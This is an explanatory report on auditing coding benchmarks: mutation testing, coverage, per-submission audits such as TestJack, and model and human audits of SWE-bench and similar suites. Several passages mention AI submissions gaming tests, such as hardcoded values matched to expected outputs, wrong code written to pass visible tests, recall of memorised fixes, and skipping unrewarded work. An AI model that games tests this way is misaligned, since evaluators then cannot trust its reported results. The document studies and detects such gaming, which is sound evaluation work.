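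Other recent systems divide the work in a similar way. *AutoCode* (2025) calls the validator the cornerstone of its method and uses it to filter everything the generator produces. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) has a model write a short Python program that outputs "YES" or "NO" for each input. *Solvita* (2026) uses "certified test suite" for the combined work of a generator, a validator, a checker and a solver, all written by a model. Its checker has to verify an output independently instead of comparing it with a stored one. An auditor of a suite described as certified should therefore ask what each of these programs was tested on.

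Some validators and checkers are still too hard for a model to write reliably. For example, a problem statement might guarantee that a graph contains a route through every point exactly once, and checking this can be harder than solving the problem. Shi and colleagues report that people had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems. They also reviewed by hand every validator and checker that the attacks had changed.

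Even after these repairs, about 4% of the programs labelled correct fail the improved CodeContests+ tests. Shi and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to bugs that the old tests missed. Xie and colleagues' results make that plausible, since 2.9% of the accepted programs in their AtCoder sample were wrong. But the failure rate would also count any correct program that the tests wrongly reject, and someone would have to certify each failure to tell the two apart.

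## Checking that a test suite catches wrong solutions

The three sorting tests used earlier (the empty list, [2, 1] and [3, 1, 2]) are all correct, but the faulty program that goes through the list only once passes all of them. Checking each test separately can't reveal this gap, because the test that would expose the program is missing from the suite. An auditor also has to check which wrong programs the whole suite accepts.

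### Running the tests on the unsolved task

The simplest check is to run the suite on the starting code, before anyone has solved the task. Suppose the sorting task starts with a function that returns its input unchanged. The empty-list test already passes, so passing it later is no evidence that a submission did anything. The other two tests fail, as they should. If all three passed, a system could get full marks for submitting the starting file unchanged.

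SWE-bench is a benchmark of bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. A system receives one of these along with the project's code and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. Each task has at least one test that fails before the developers' own fix and passes after it, so the tests are known to reject the unfixed code. Many tasks also have tests that pass both before and after the fix, which can show that a patch broke something else but not that it solved the problem.

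Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench ran only the test files that the developers' fix had changed. They ran every test file in each project on 877 passing patches from three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 tasks that software developers had screened. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passed.

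A test that fails on the unsolved task may still be weak. It may fail only because a function does not exist yet, and pass as soon as a submission adds any function with that name.

### Code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of the branches at its decision points, that run during the tests. A correct sorting program might go through the list as many times as the list has elements, swapping neighbors whenever the left value is larger. The test [2, 1] runs every line of this program and takes both branches, because the first pass swaps the numbers and the second finds them in order. This one test gives 100% coverage, but a faulty program that goes through the list only once would also pass it. Coverage would be 100% even if the test didn't check the output.

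Coverage also does not measure missing code. If a submission ignores a requirement, it has no lines for that requirement, and the tests may still run every line it contains. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because the tests have not checked the behavior of any line they do not run.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) studied over 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Coverage was a useful indicator of which models' tests would catch the real bugs when the models worked from the corrected code, but it was unreliable when they worked from the buggy code. If a model copies a bug into a test's expected output, as in the delivery-charge example, the test covers the faulty line but still passes.

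### Mutation score

Mutation testing measures whether tests notice faults that someone has planted. A mutant is a copy of the reference solution with one small change. The mutation score is

mutants that the suite catches / mutants that really differ from the reference.

Here are five mutants of the correct sorting program, run on the three original tests.

| Change to the program | Result on the three tests | An input that exposes the fault |
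|---|---|---|
| Swaps neighbors when the left value is smaller | Caught by [2, 1] | [2, 1] |
| Skips the first pair in every pass | Caught by [2, 1] | [2, 1] |
| Makes one pass | Missed | [3, 2, 1] |
| Makes two passes | Missed | [4, 3, 2, 1] |
| Also swaps equal neighbors | Passes | None |

The last mutant gives the same output as the reference for every list, because swapping two equal numbers changes nothing. It is an equivalent mutant, and no correct test can catch it. The other four mutants differ from the reference and the suite catches two of them, so the mutation score is 2/4, or 50%. Counting the equivalent mutant would give 2/5, or 40%. Adding the test [3, 2, 1] raises the score to 75%, and adding [4, 3, 2, 1] raises it to 100%.

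A score of 100% means only that the suite catches every fault that someone planted. The improved suite still passes a program that sorts the list and deletes repeated values, because none of the five tests uses a list with repeated numbers.

The denominator is also hard to determine, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent to the original program, while *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats the share as negligible and removes only duplicates. If 20% of the mutants were equivalent and stayed in the denominator, a suite that caught all the others would score only 80%.

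Mutation testing also needs tests that pass on the starting program. If that program has a bug, this requirement excludes the tests that expose it, so Zhao and colleagues did not use mutation scores for tests written from buggy code.

### CodeAssay's tests and audit

*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage and mutation scores for a benchmark of 185 Python tasks. Each task has public tests, which a model can use to write and repair its program, and hidden tests, which alone determine its grade. The tool mutmut made 4,008 mutants of the reference solutions by applying fixed rules, such as changing a number.

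| Tests run | Mutants caught | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Public and hidden | 3,311 | 82.6% |
| Hidden only | 2,999 | 74.8% |

The full suite runs 98.5% of the lines in the reference solutions but misses more than one mutant in six. Siddeeq and colleagues did not remove equivalent mutants, so the true scores may be higher. If a tenth of the mutants were equivalent, the scores would be about 92% and 83%. However, 312 mutants certainly differ from the reference because they fail a public test, yet they pass every hidden test, so a submission with one of those faults would pass too.

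Before grading any models, an author who had not written the tasks tried to break every reference solution and test suite. Detailed records cover 138 tasks. For 59 of them, this author built a wrong program that passed the tests. For 28, the tests required something the description did not mention, and for 7, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests.

Siddeeq and colleagues then graded the same programs with the old and new tests. Seven models, each with two prompts, wrote the programs for 135 tasks, which gives 1,890 verdicts. The audit changed 170 of them.

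| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| Gap between best and worst model, standard prompt | 11.9 points | 23.7 points |

The average hardly moved because 83 programs went from pass to fail and 87 went from fail to pass. The models wrote their programs from the repaired descriptions, so some of the 87 may have failed the old tests only because the task had changed. The gap doubled because the errors affected some models more than others.

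### Mutants written to get past the tests

CodeAssay's mutation scores depend on mutmut's simple rules, and an AI system's mistakes may be harder to catch. Kiele and colleagues compared three ways of making mutants for HumanEval and MBPP, two older benchmarks of short Python tasks. One used mutmut, and another had a language model plant a subtle bug in the reference solution without seeing the benchmark's tests. In the third, the model saw the tests and had to plant a subtle bug that passed them all.

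Kiele and colleagues used EvalPlus to find out which mutants were wrong. This 2023 project had added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval and 35 times as many to MBPP. The table gives the share of mutants that passed the original tests but failed at least one of the added ones.

| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Language model without the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
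| Language model with the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |

A high mutation score on rule-based mutants is weak evidence that a test suite will catch wrong solutions from a system that has seen the tests or can guess them. The original HumanEval suites average only 7.7 tests per problem and the MBPP suites three, so larger suites would be harder for a wrong solution to pass.

### Strengthening a fixed suite

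EvalPlus strengthened its test suites once and then applied them to every submission. Two later projects did the same for SWE-bench. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests and looked for patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. Two of the researchers reviewed each difference. One task was to fit a curve to paired x and y values when some were missing. The original test removed values from both lists, and a patch that passed it crashed when only x values were missing.

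"UTBoost: Rigorous Evaluation of Coding Agents on SWE-Bench" reports 36 tasks with insufficient tests across two editions of SWE-bench, and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. Some passed because of a fault in the program that reads the test results. When a result took up two lines of the log, the program could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the name of the test. A wrong patch can therefore pass even when the suite contains a test that it fails.

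*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants to decide which tests to add. It first generates tests from the task and the developers' fix, then adds tests for nearby lines that those tests don't run. Next, a model writes the mutants, which are altered versions of the fix, and three model judges vote on whether each is equivalent to the original. If a wrong version passes, the suite needs another test. If an equivalent version fails, some test is too strict and a model loosens it.

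One Django task required the code to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail with a numeric one. Across 500 tasks, most of the improvement came from the first round of generated tests and from the mutants.

| Tests added | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Average drop in success rate |
|---|---|---|
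| First generated tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests from mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

The full suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 tasks checked for details of the developers' fix that the task did not require. They corrected these tests, and the 19.8% reflects the corrections. If those 53 tasks keep only their original tests, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15.2%.

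### How TestJack audits a submission

TestJack examines each submission that has passed the official tests and searches for a requirement that it violates. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the behavior at stake as three nested sets:

checked by the official tests ⊆ required by the task ⊆ shown by the reference solution.

Sorting words by length illustrates the difference. Suppose the official suite has one test, which checks that "bb", "a" becomes "a", "bb", and the reference solution keeps words of equal length in their original order.

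| Behavior | Official tests check it | Task requires it | Reference shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bb", "a" becomes "a", "bb" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "ccc", "a", "bb" becomes "a", "bb", "ccc" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "bb", "aa" stays as "bb", "aa" | No | No | Yes |

A useful new test checks behavior like that in the second row. A model that writes tests from the task alone may misread the task or work out an expected output incorrectly. Running the test on the reference solution exposes many of these mistakes, because the reference fails the test. A model that writes tests from the reference alone may test for the behavior in the third row, and such a test would reject correct programs that order ties differently. TestJack therefore takes its requirements from the task and uses the reference to check the tests.

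An agent running GPT-5.5 works with three copies of the project.

| Copy | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Null | The original code | Shows which official tests pass before any work |
| Model | The original code with the submission | Shows which of the submission's lines never run and whether it fails a new test |
| Reference | The original code with the reference solution | Shows whether a new test accepts that solution |

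The agent splits the task text into requirements, typically 15 to 60, and notes which ones the official tests check. It also looks for code that seems designed to pass the tests, such as a hardcoded value that matches an expected output. It then writes tests for the requirements that the submission may violate, with up to three rounds of writing and checking.

A new test becomes a witness test if it checks something the task requires, the reference passes it, the submission fails it, and a second agent, the reviewer, accepts it. The reviewer has instructions to treat the task text as the only authority on what the program should do. It rejects tests that demand exact error messages, a particular output order or certain internal functions, unless the task or an established public interface requires them. It also rejects a test if the only apparent reason for including it is that this submission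 fails it.

One witness test concerns Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record the image files for each album, which required a new database column. The official test checked only that the program found a file called cover.jpg in a folder. A submission from GPT-5.6 Sol found the file but never created the column, so it had nowhere to store the result. TestJack's test ran the project's own database setup and checked for the column. The reference solution passed this test, but the submission failed it, along with existing project tests that the benchmark did not run.

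Some requirements are only implied, which makes them harder to judge. Yao and colleagues propose using the evaluated models' submissions to judge them. If the text doesn't state a requirement and most models' passing submissions don't address it, they call it ambiguous and don't count failures against any model. If at most half of the models' passing submissions don't address it, they conclude that a reader could have inferred it. They acknowledge that this rule can excuse real faults, because models may share a misreading or skip work that earns no reward.

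The rule covers a case in Updo, a program that monitors websites. Updo counts a site as recovered after a set number of successful checks and reports how many checks have succeeded. With the number set to two, the reference solution reset its counter before reporting and gave 0, while all seven submissions gave 2. The task did not specify when to reset the counter, so a test that expected 0 would have failed seven reasonable programs.

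### A third of passing submissions refuted

Yao and colleagues collected 8,862 attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks. The official tests had passed 4,487 of them. TestJack found a witness test against 1,545 of these, or 34.4%. The success rate therefore falls from 4,487/8,862, or 50.6%, to

(4,487 − 1,545) / 8,862 = 2,942 / 8,862 = 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing | Refuted | Share refuted | Success rate before and after |
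|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |

DeepSWE accounts for four-fifths of the refutations. Without it, TestJack refutes 305 of 1,639 passing submissions, or 18.6%. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, with about 55 attempts at each, so an auditor that misreads one task can repeat the mistake dozens of times. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from two tasks.

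DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its makers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weak tests that SWE-bench takes from existing projects. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of benchmark and model, because Yao and colleagues used only GPT-5.6 Sol for both SWE-bench editions, while the DeepSWE attempts came from several models.

### How far to trust the refutations

TestJack assumes that the reference solution does everything the task requires. If the reference lacks a required behavior, it fails a good new test of that behavior, and TestJack discards the test. This makes the count of wrong submissions too low. The count can also be too high, because if the reference does something wrong and the task text is vague, the reviewer may accept a test that requires the wrong behavior.

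The other assumption is that a model can tell a requirement from an incidental choice, which can be difficult. In one task from Open Library, an online book catalog, a program had to move readers' notes from one book record to another and report how many it could not move. The official test had only one conflicting note, so it could not catch a submission that always reported 1 when any conflict occurred. TestJack added a test with several conflicts. Yao and colleagues concede that the task's wording, "one failure", could support the submission's reading, and they rely more on two other tests. One showed that the submission failed to move notes that had no conflict, and the other showed that a function it had left unchanged still deleted notes.

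Yao and colleagues report no human review of the 1,545 refutations. Each refutation has a test that anyone can rerun to confirm that the submission and the reference differ, but a model judges whether the difference violates the task. A cheaper variant of TestJack refuted 1,822 DeepSWE submissions, and the full audit refuted 1,240. The two sets share about 900 submissions, compared with about 790 expected by chance. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. By their majority rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one ambiguous requirement.

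Earlier work by Wang, Pradel and Liu shows how often people can settle such cases. Their tool, PatchDiff, has a model write tests that one patch passes and another fails. It reruns each test 20 times under both patches to remove tests with unstable results. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches from the three AI tools behaved differently from the developers' fix. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand.

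| Verdict on the divergent patch | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide from the task and the project | 51 | 66.2% |

One undecided case involved a crash when saving a chart to a file and loading it again. The AI's patch removed the link between the chart and its drawing surface, while the developers' fix kept the surface accessible after loading. The person who reported the bug had asked only for the crash to stop.

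Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, including those that failed the projects' other tests. They calculate that this inflated the tools' success rates by 6.4 percentage points on average (their abstract gives 6.2). If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. Most of the uncertainty comes from incomplete task descriptions, so more testing would not remove it.

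The 28.6% does not apply directly to TestJack, because its reviewer tries to remove differences that the task does not cover. If, pessimistically, only 28.6% of the 1,545 refutations were right, the corrected success rate would be about 45.6% instead of 33.2%. The audits also give different results on the same benchmark.

| Method, on SWE-bench Verified | Passing patches examined | Share judged wrong | Human checking |
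|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff and all project tests | 877 | About 11% (estimate) | 77 divergent patches |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% | New tests for all 500 tasks |
| TestJack | 805 | 7.6% | None reported |

These percentages describe different AI systems, so they do not show which method is most accurate. TestJack's figure is the lowest of the three, which is some evidence that it does not just refute whatever it examines.

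### One suite for everyone or an audit of each submission

A fixed suite applies the same tests to every system. Its makers can publish it, and a developer who disputes a verdict can point to the test responsible. An audit of each submission, however, may catch a larger share of the errors in some systems' work than in others'. Suppose 30% of the passing submissions from each of two systems are wrong, and the audit catches 80% of the wrong submissions from one system and 50% from the other. The measured error rates would be 24% and 15%, although the true rate is 30% for both.

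A fixed suite can also be strong even if its author never sees the submissions. In their AtCoder study, Xie and colleagues measured how many of the programs rejected by the contest site each suite caught, excluding those rejected only for being too slow. The official suites caught 93.6%. Five coding agents wrote suites without seeing the programs, and these caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. The same number of random inputs did 10.9 percentage points worse than the official suites. But the official suites caught 1,136 wrong programs that one agent's tests missed, so new tests should supplement the old ones rather than replace them.

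Each submission should be examined because some faults depend on choices that no test author would foresee. One DeepSWE task was to build a store for cookies, the small pieces of data that websites leave with a visitor. The store had to send cookies marked "secure" only over encrypted connections. The official tests checked that it could import ordinary cookies, and separately that it protected secure cookies it had received directly. One submission dropped the "secure" mark during import, but passed because no test imported a secure cookie. The fault appeared only when an auditor read that submission's code and tried the two features together.

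Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on 2,931 passing submissions from DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. Its fixed tests rejected 248 of them and caught only 9.9% of the submissions that TestJack had refuted. This comparison favors TestJack because it treats TestJack's verdicts as the standard. But it does show that the two methods mostly catch different submissions, since TestJack had refuted only about half of the 248.

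An evaluator can combine the two methods by adding the tests from individual audits to a new edition of the fixed suite, as Wang, Pradel and Liu propose. Rerunning every stored submission on that edition ensures that all systems face the same tests again. Someone should first check each test against the task text, because a mistaken test in the shared suite affects every system, as the Updo counter test would have done.

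## Using AI models to audit tests and graders

A model can also audit the benchmark. It reads a task's text, tests, reference solution and grading program, and reports inconsistencies between them. Some of its reports will be mistaken, so an evaluator has to decide which ones to believe. The easiest reports to trust include evidence that anyone can rerun, such as a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Other reports depend on the model's interpretation of the task, so the evaluator needs to know how often such interpretations have been right.

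### Findings that anyone can rerun

*Veritas* (2026) describes an auditor agent that reads a grader's source code, writes trial answers and lists suspected faults. The agent produced 723 findings for 82 tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 of these findings on the real reference data and confirmed that the graders for 27 tasks (33%) accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. The count rises to 62 tasks (76%) if it includes findings that passed review but that nobody executed.

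One faulty grader scores lists of genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. It calculates precision from the true genes only, so wrong genes in the list don't lower the score. Anyone can confirm this by adding wrong genes to a correct list and running the grader again.

A rerun seldom settles everything, because someone still has to say what the task requires.

| Claim | What anyone can rerun | What remains a judgment |
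|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts a wrong answer | The wrong answer, on the real grader | That the answer is wrong |
| A test requires a name the task never gives | The reference solution with that name changed | That a reader could not have guessed the name |
| A test rejects a correct solution | The solution, on the real test | That the solution is correct |

Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that proving a test too strict is harder than proving it too weak. A wrong patch that passes shows that the test is too weak, but a failing patch doesn't show that the test is too strict, because the patch itself may be wrong.

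### A test that requires an unstated name

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of data a variable holds. For a variable "a" marked as text, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

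The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and a test file begins by importing it. That name does not appear in the task text. If a submission does the same work in a function with another name, the import fails and Python runs none of the tests in the file.

An auditor can demonstrate this fault without writing a new solution, by renaming the function everywhere in the developers' own fix and rerunning the tests. The diagrams come out as before, but the tests fail. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) reports a similar check on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 software tasks. Withholding a single hidden name from the reference solution stopped the affected tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

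Ding's automatic audit found that 25 of the 98 tasks have a test that depends on a name or file path that the task's text neither states nor implies. On examples set aside for checking, 89.2% of the dependencies it reported were real, and it found 92.9% of the real ones. In four other benchmarks, the problem affected a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions were release notes or summaries written by language models. The problem was almost absent among tasks that the benchmark makers had screened or had written to match the tests.

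Renaming doesn't help when the dispute is about behavior. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django task to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values also stops the crash, and it matches how the field already treats other invalid dates, but it fails the test. Running the fix can't settle whether it is correct, because that depends on how one reads the task.

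### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks, take their tests from pull requests, which are changes developers proposed to real projects. People wrote most of these tests, so the audits are weak evidence of how often machine-written tests are wrong. The audits are better evidence about auditors, because models and engineers examined some of the same tasks.

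OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
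| Tests check behavior that the task did not request | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The pylint task belongs in the first row. OpenAI's example for the second row is a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three reported problems with one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one of them.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model often failed them, and faulty tests cause failures. The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it that way. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. The audit provides almost no evidence about tests that are too lenient, since those help a model to pass.

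Over-strict tests can also reward a model for having memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro as well, later in 2026. An automatic filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks.

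In the first review, agents based on OpenAI's Codex inspected each project, ran tests and studied how models had failed. After several independent repeats, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The kinds of fault reported by the agents and the engineers overlapped in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

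The agreement is encouraging, but both groups saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. Nobody reviewed the other 445 in the same way, so the comparison cannot show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

The engineers had to form their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. *TeamBench* (2026) shows why this order is sensible. Three models judged whether each of 285 runs deserved to pass. When they could see the grader's verdict, their agreement was 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance. When the verdict was hidden, their agreement on the same runs fell to 0.07. A model auditor that confirms a grader's verdict after seeing it therefore adds little evidence.

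### Auditors tested against known faults

An auditor's recall is the share of real faults it finds, and its precision is the share of its findings that are real. Both are hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a benchmark.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings and has it look for contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. One instruction names a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another requires drugs to be given as SMILES strings, which encode molecular structures as text, but the grading script checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Nine outside experts had helped review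 the benchmark before its release.

These 12 faults show that BenchGuard finds real errors, but they can't be used to estimate how many it misses, because BenchGuard produced the list. To estimate recall, Tu and colleagues used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had revised 17 of them, and the researchers divided the revisions into 24 issues. Five models together matched 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%), and the best single model matched 13 (54.2%).

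A model also decided which findings matched which issues. Tu and colleagues checked the 20 matches by hand and found no mistakes, though two other models given the same task counted 19 and 17 matches. Some of the researchers work for Phylo, which published the revised tasks. They state that the experts worked independently of BenchGuard.

Combining five models raises recall but gives people more reports to read. The models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, counting repeats. Requiring at least three models to report an issue would leave only 11 of the 24. Most of the unmatched findings were generic complaints, disputes about defensible methods or minor clarifications. However, five tasks had strong signs of errors that the experts had not corrected. In one, the reference solution drops two samples with no disclosure, and all five models reported this.

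In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Its agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks, meaning roughly that a competent developer could not tell from the task text what would pass. The rates ranged from 13.2% for mathematics to 42.2% for safety.

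Wang and colleagues measured the tool's recall against repairs by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The repairs dealt with 21 issues of the kind the tool looks for, and it had found 14 of them. People reviewed samples of the tool's findings to measure its precision.

| Auditor | Standard of comparison | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, five models | 24 issues from expert revisions | 83.3% | Not measured |
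| BenchGuard, best single model | The same 24 issues | 54.2% | Not measured |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | 21 issues that maintainers fixed | 66.7% | At least 58.3% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, 12 benchmarks | Human review of 56 major findings | Not measured | 73% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, SWE-bench Verified | Human review of 25 major findings | Not measured | 92% |

These figures count only exact matches. Including findings that identify the right area but not the exact fault raises recall on Terminal-Bench 2 to 81.0% and the two precision figures from human review to 91% and 96%. The 58.3% is a minimum because the maintainers did not fix every fault. The 92% comes from a version of the audit that could also read recorded attempts by AI systems. It is based on only 25 findings, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 98%.

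People reviewed 56 of the findings, but none came from the medical or safety benchmarks, where the tool reported its highest rates. The 25.7% figure for the whole collection is therefore based on a model's judgments, only some of which people have checked.

Matching individual faults is a stricter test than matching tasks, because an auditor might flag a broken task for a reason unrelated to its actual fault. Aggarwal and Hu cite a separate project, Task Verification Bench, which found that counting such flags as successes overstates recall by up to 54 percentage points.

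Aggarwal and Hu look only for over-strict tests. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the task text and tests and rate each task from 1 to 4. A task counts as over-strict if both rate it 3 or higher. On 206 tasks they had not used to develop their instructions, the pair flagged 89% of those that earlier human audits had found over-strict and 4% of those known to be fine. GPT alone wrongly flagged 18% of the fine tasks. Claude alone did exactly as well as the pair on this sample.

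The 4% figure may be too low for ordinary tasks. A task counted as fine only if three annotators rated it clean and leading AI systems had a success rate of at least 90% on it, which makes the set unusually clear-cut. Agreement between the two models was 0.82 on the 206 tasks but only 0.61 on all of SWE-bench Verified. Running the same instructions twice also changed the joint verdict on 6 of 138 tasks.

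### Five counts of faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

Auditors have examined the same 731 public tasks in several ways. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised edition, combined model audits with human review and repaired or removed 480 tasks.

| Auditor | What counts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit, task files only | Major fault | 85 | 11.6% |
| OpenAI's agents and a researcher | Broken | 200 | 27.4% |
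| OpenAI's engineers | Broken | 249 | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu's two models | Over-strict tests | 258 | 35.3% |
| Makers of SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Repaired or removed | 480 | 65.7% |

Much of the spread comes from how serious a fault must be for each auditor to count it. Including minor faults would raise the first row to 227 tasks, or 31.1%. Aggarwal and Hu's figure covers only one kind of fault, but it includes 143 mild cases. A team repairing a benchmark may also fix problems that would never have changed a verdict.

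A different threshold cannot explain every gap between model and human audits. On SWE-bench Verified, Auto Benchmark Audit flagged 57 tasks from their files alone, 21 of them as major. OpenAI's engineers had found 82 faulty tasks in their sample, so the tool missed at least 25 of those. A clean report from a model auditor is therefore weak evidence that a task is sound.

### Higher scores after removing tasks

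Wang and colleagues report that removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These figures are almost certainly percentage points, the unit used in their detailed results. The leading system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when only the tasks flagged for major faults were removed, and to 90.8% when those flagged for minor faults were removed as well.

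A rise of this size does not show that the removed tasks were faulty. If a system scores s overall, and an auditor removes a share r of the tasks, on which the system scores q, its new score is

(s − r·q) / (1 − r).

Suppose a system solves 380 of 500 tasks, or 76%. An auditor then removes 80 tasks that are sound but hard, of which the system had solved 20. The system's score rises by 9.7 points, to 85.7% (360 of 420).

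Wang and colleagues considered a related objection, that an auditor that can read failed attempts might simply flag the tasks the AI system failed. They found that the auditor also flagged many tasks the system had passed, which is evidence against the simplest form of this bias. But removing flagged tasks raises the average score only if systems did worse on those tasks than on the rest, and they could do worse either because the tasks were faulty or because they were hard.

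Aggarwal and Hu have better evidence, because they kept the tasks and changed the tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the requirements that the two models had judged excessive, then regraded 2,186 failed patches from 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Under the revised tests, 61% of these patches passed. Counting those as correct would raise each submission's score by 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

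Loosening a test can also allow wrong patches to pass, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on tasks that neither model had flagged. When Claude could leave those tests unchanged, it changed none of them. When it had to loosen them, 29% of the failed patches passed. The higher rate on the flagged tasks, 61%, suggests that many of the patches rejected there were correct, but some of the 61% are probably wrong patches that passed only because the test was weaker.

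Starting from failures also limits which faults an auditor can find. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs that graders had marked as failures, and acknowledges that such a sample cannot reveal false accepts. The makers of SWE-Bench Pro V2 flagged 54 tasks by examining failed runs and 161 by comparing the text, tests and reference solutions. Only 15 tasks were in both groups.

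*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. In one task, an operator should report whether a value is absent from a list. The value 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the correct result is "true", but the test expects "false", an error that readers can confirm without trusting Claude.

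After the ScienceAgentBench team fixed faults that BenchGuard had flagged, four of five reported results rose, by up to 2.0 points, and one fell by 1.9. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that a leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset, so that readers can see how much of a change in score comes from the choice of tasks.

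### Blind spots that models share

If one model writes a test and a similar model audits it, both may misread the task in the same way. Models do share mistakes, as when several model-written programs outvoted a correct answer on Codeforces. But in BenchGuard's trial, the issues that different models missed overlapped only partly. Five models together found seven more issues than the best one alone, and the only issue none of them found was an ambiguous use of "frequency ratio". This supports auditing with models from different developers.

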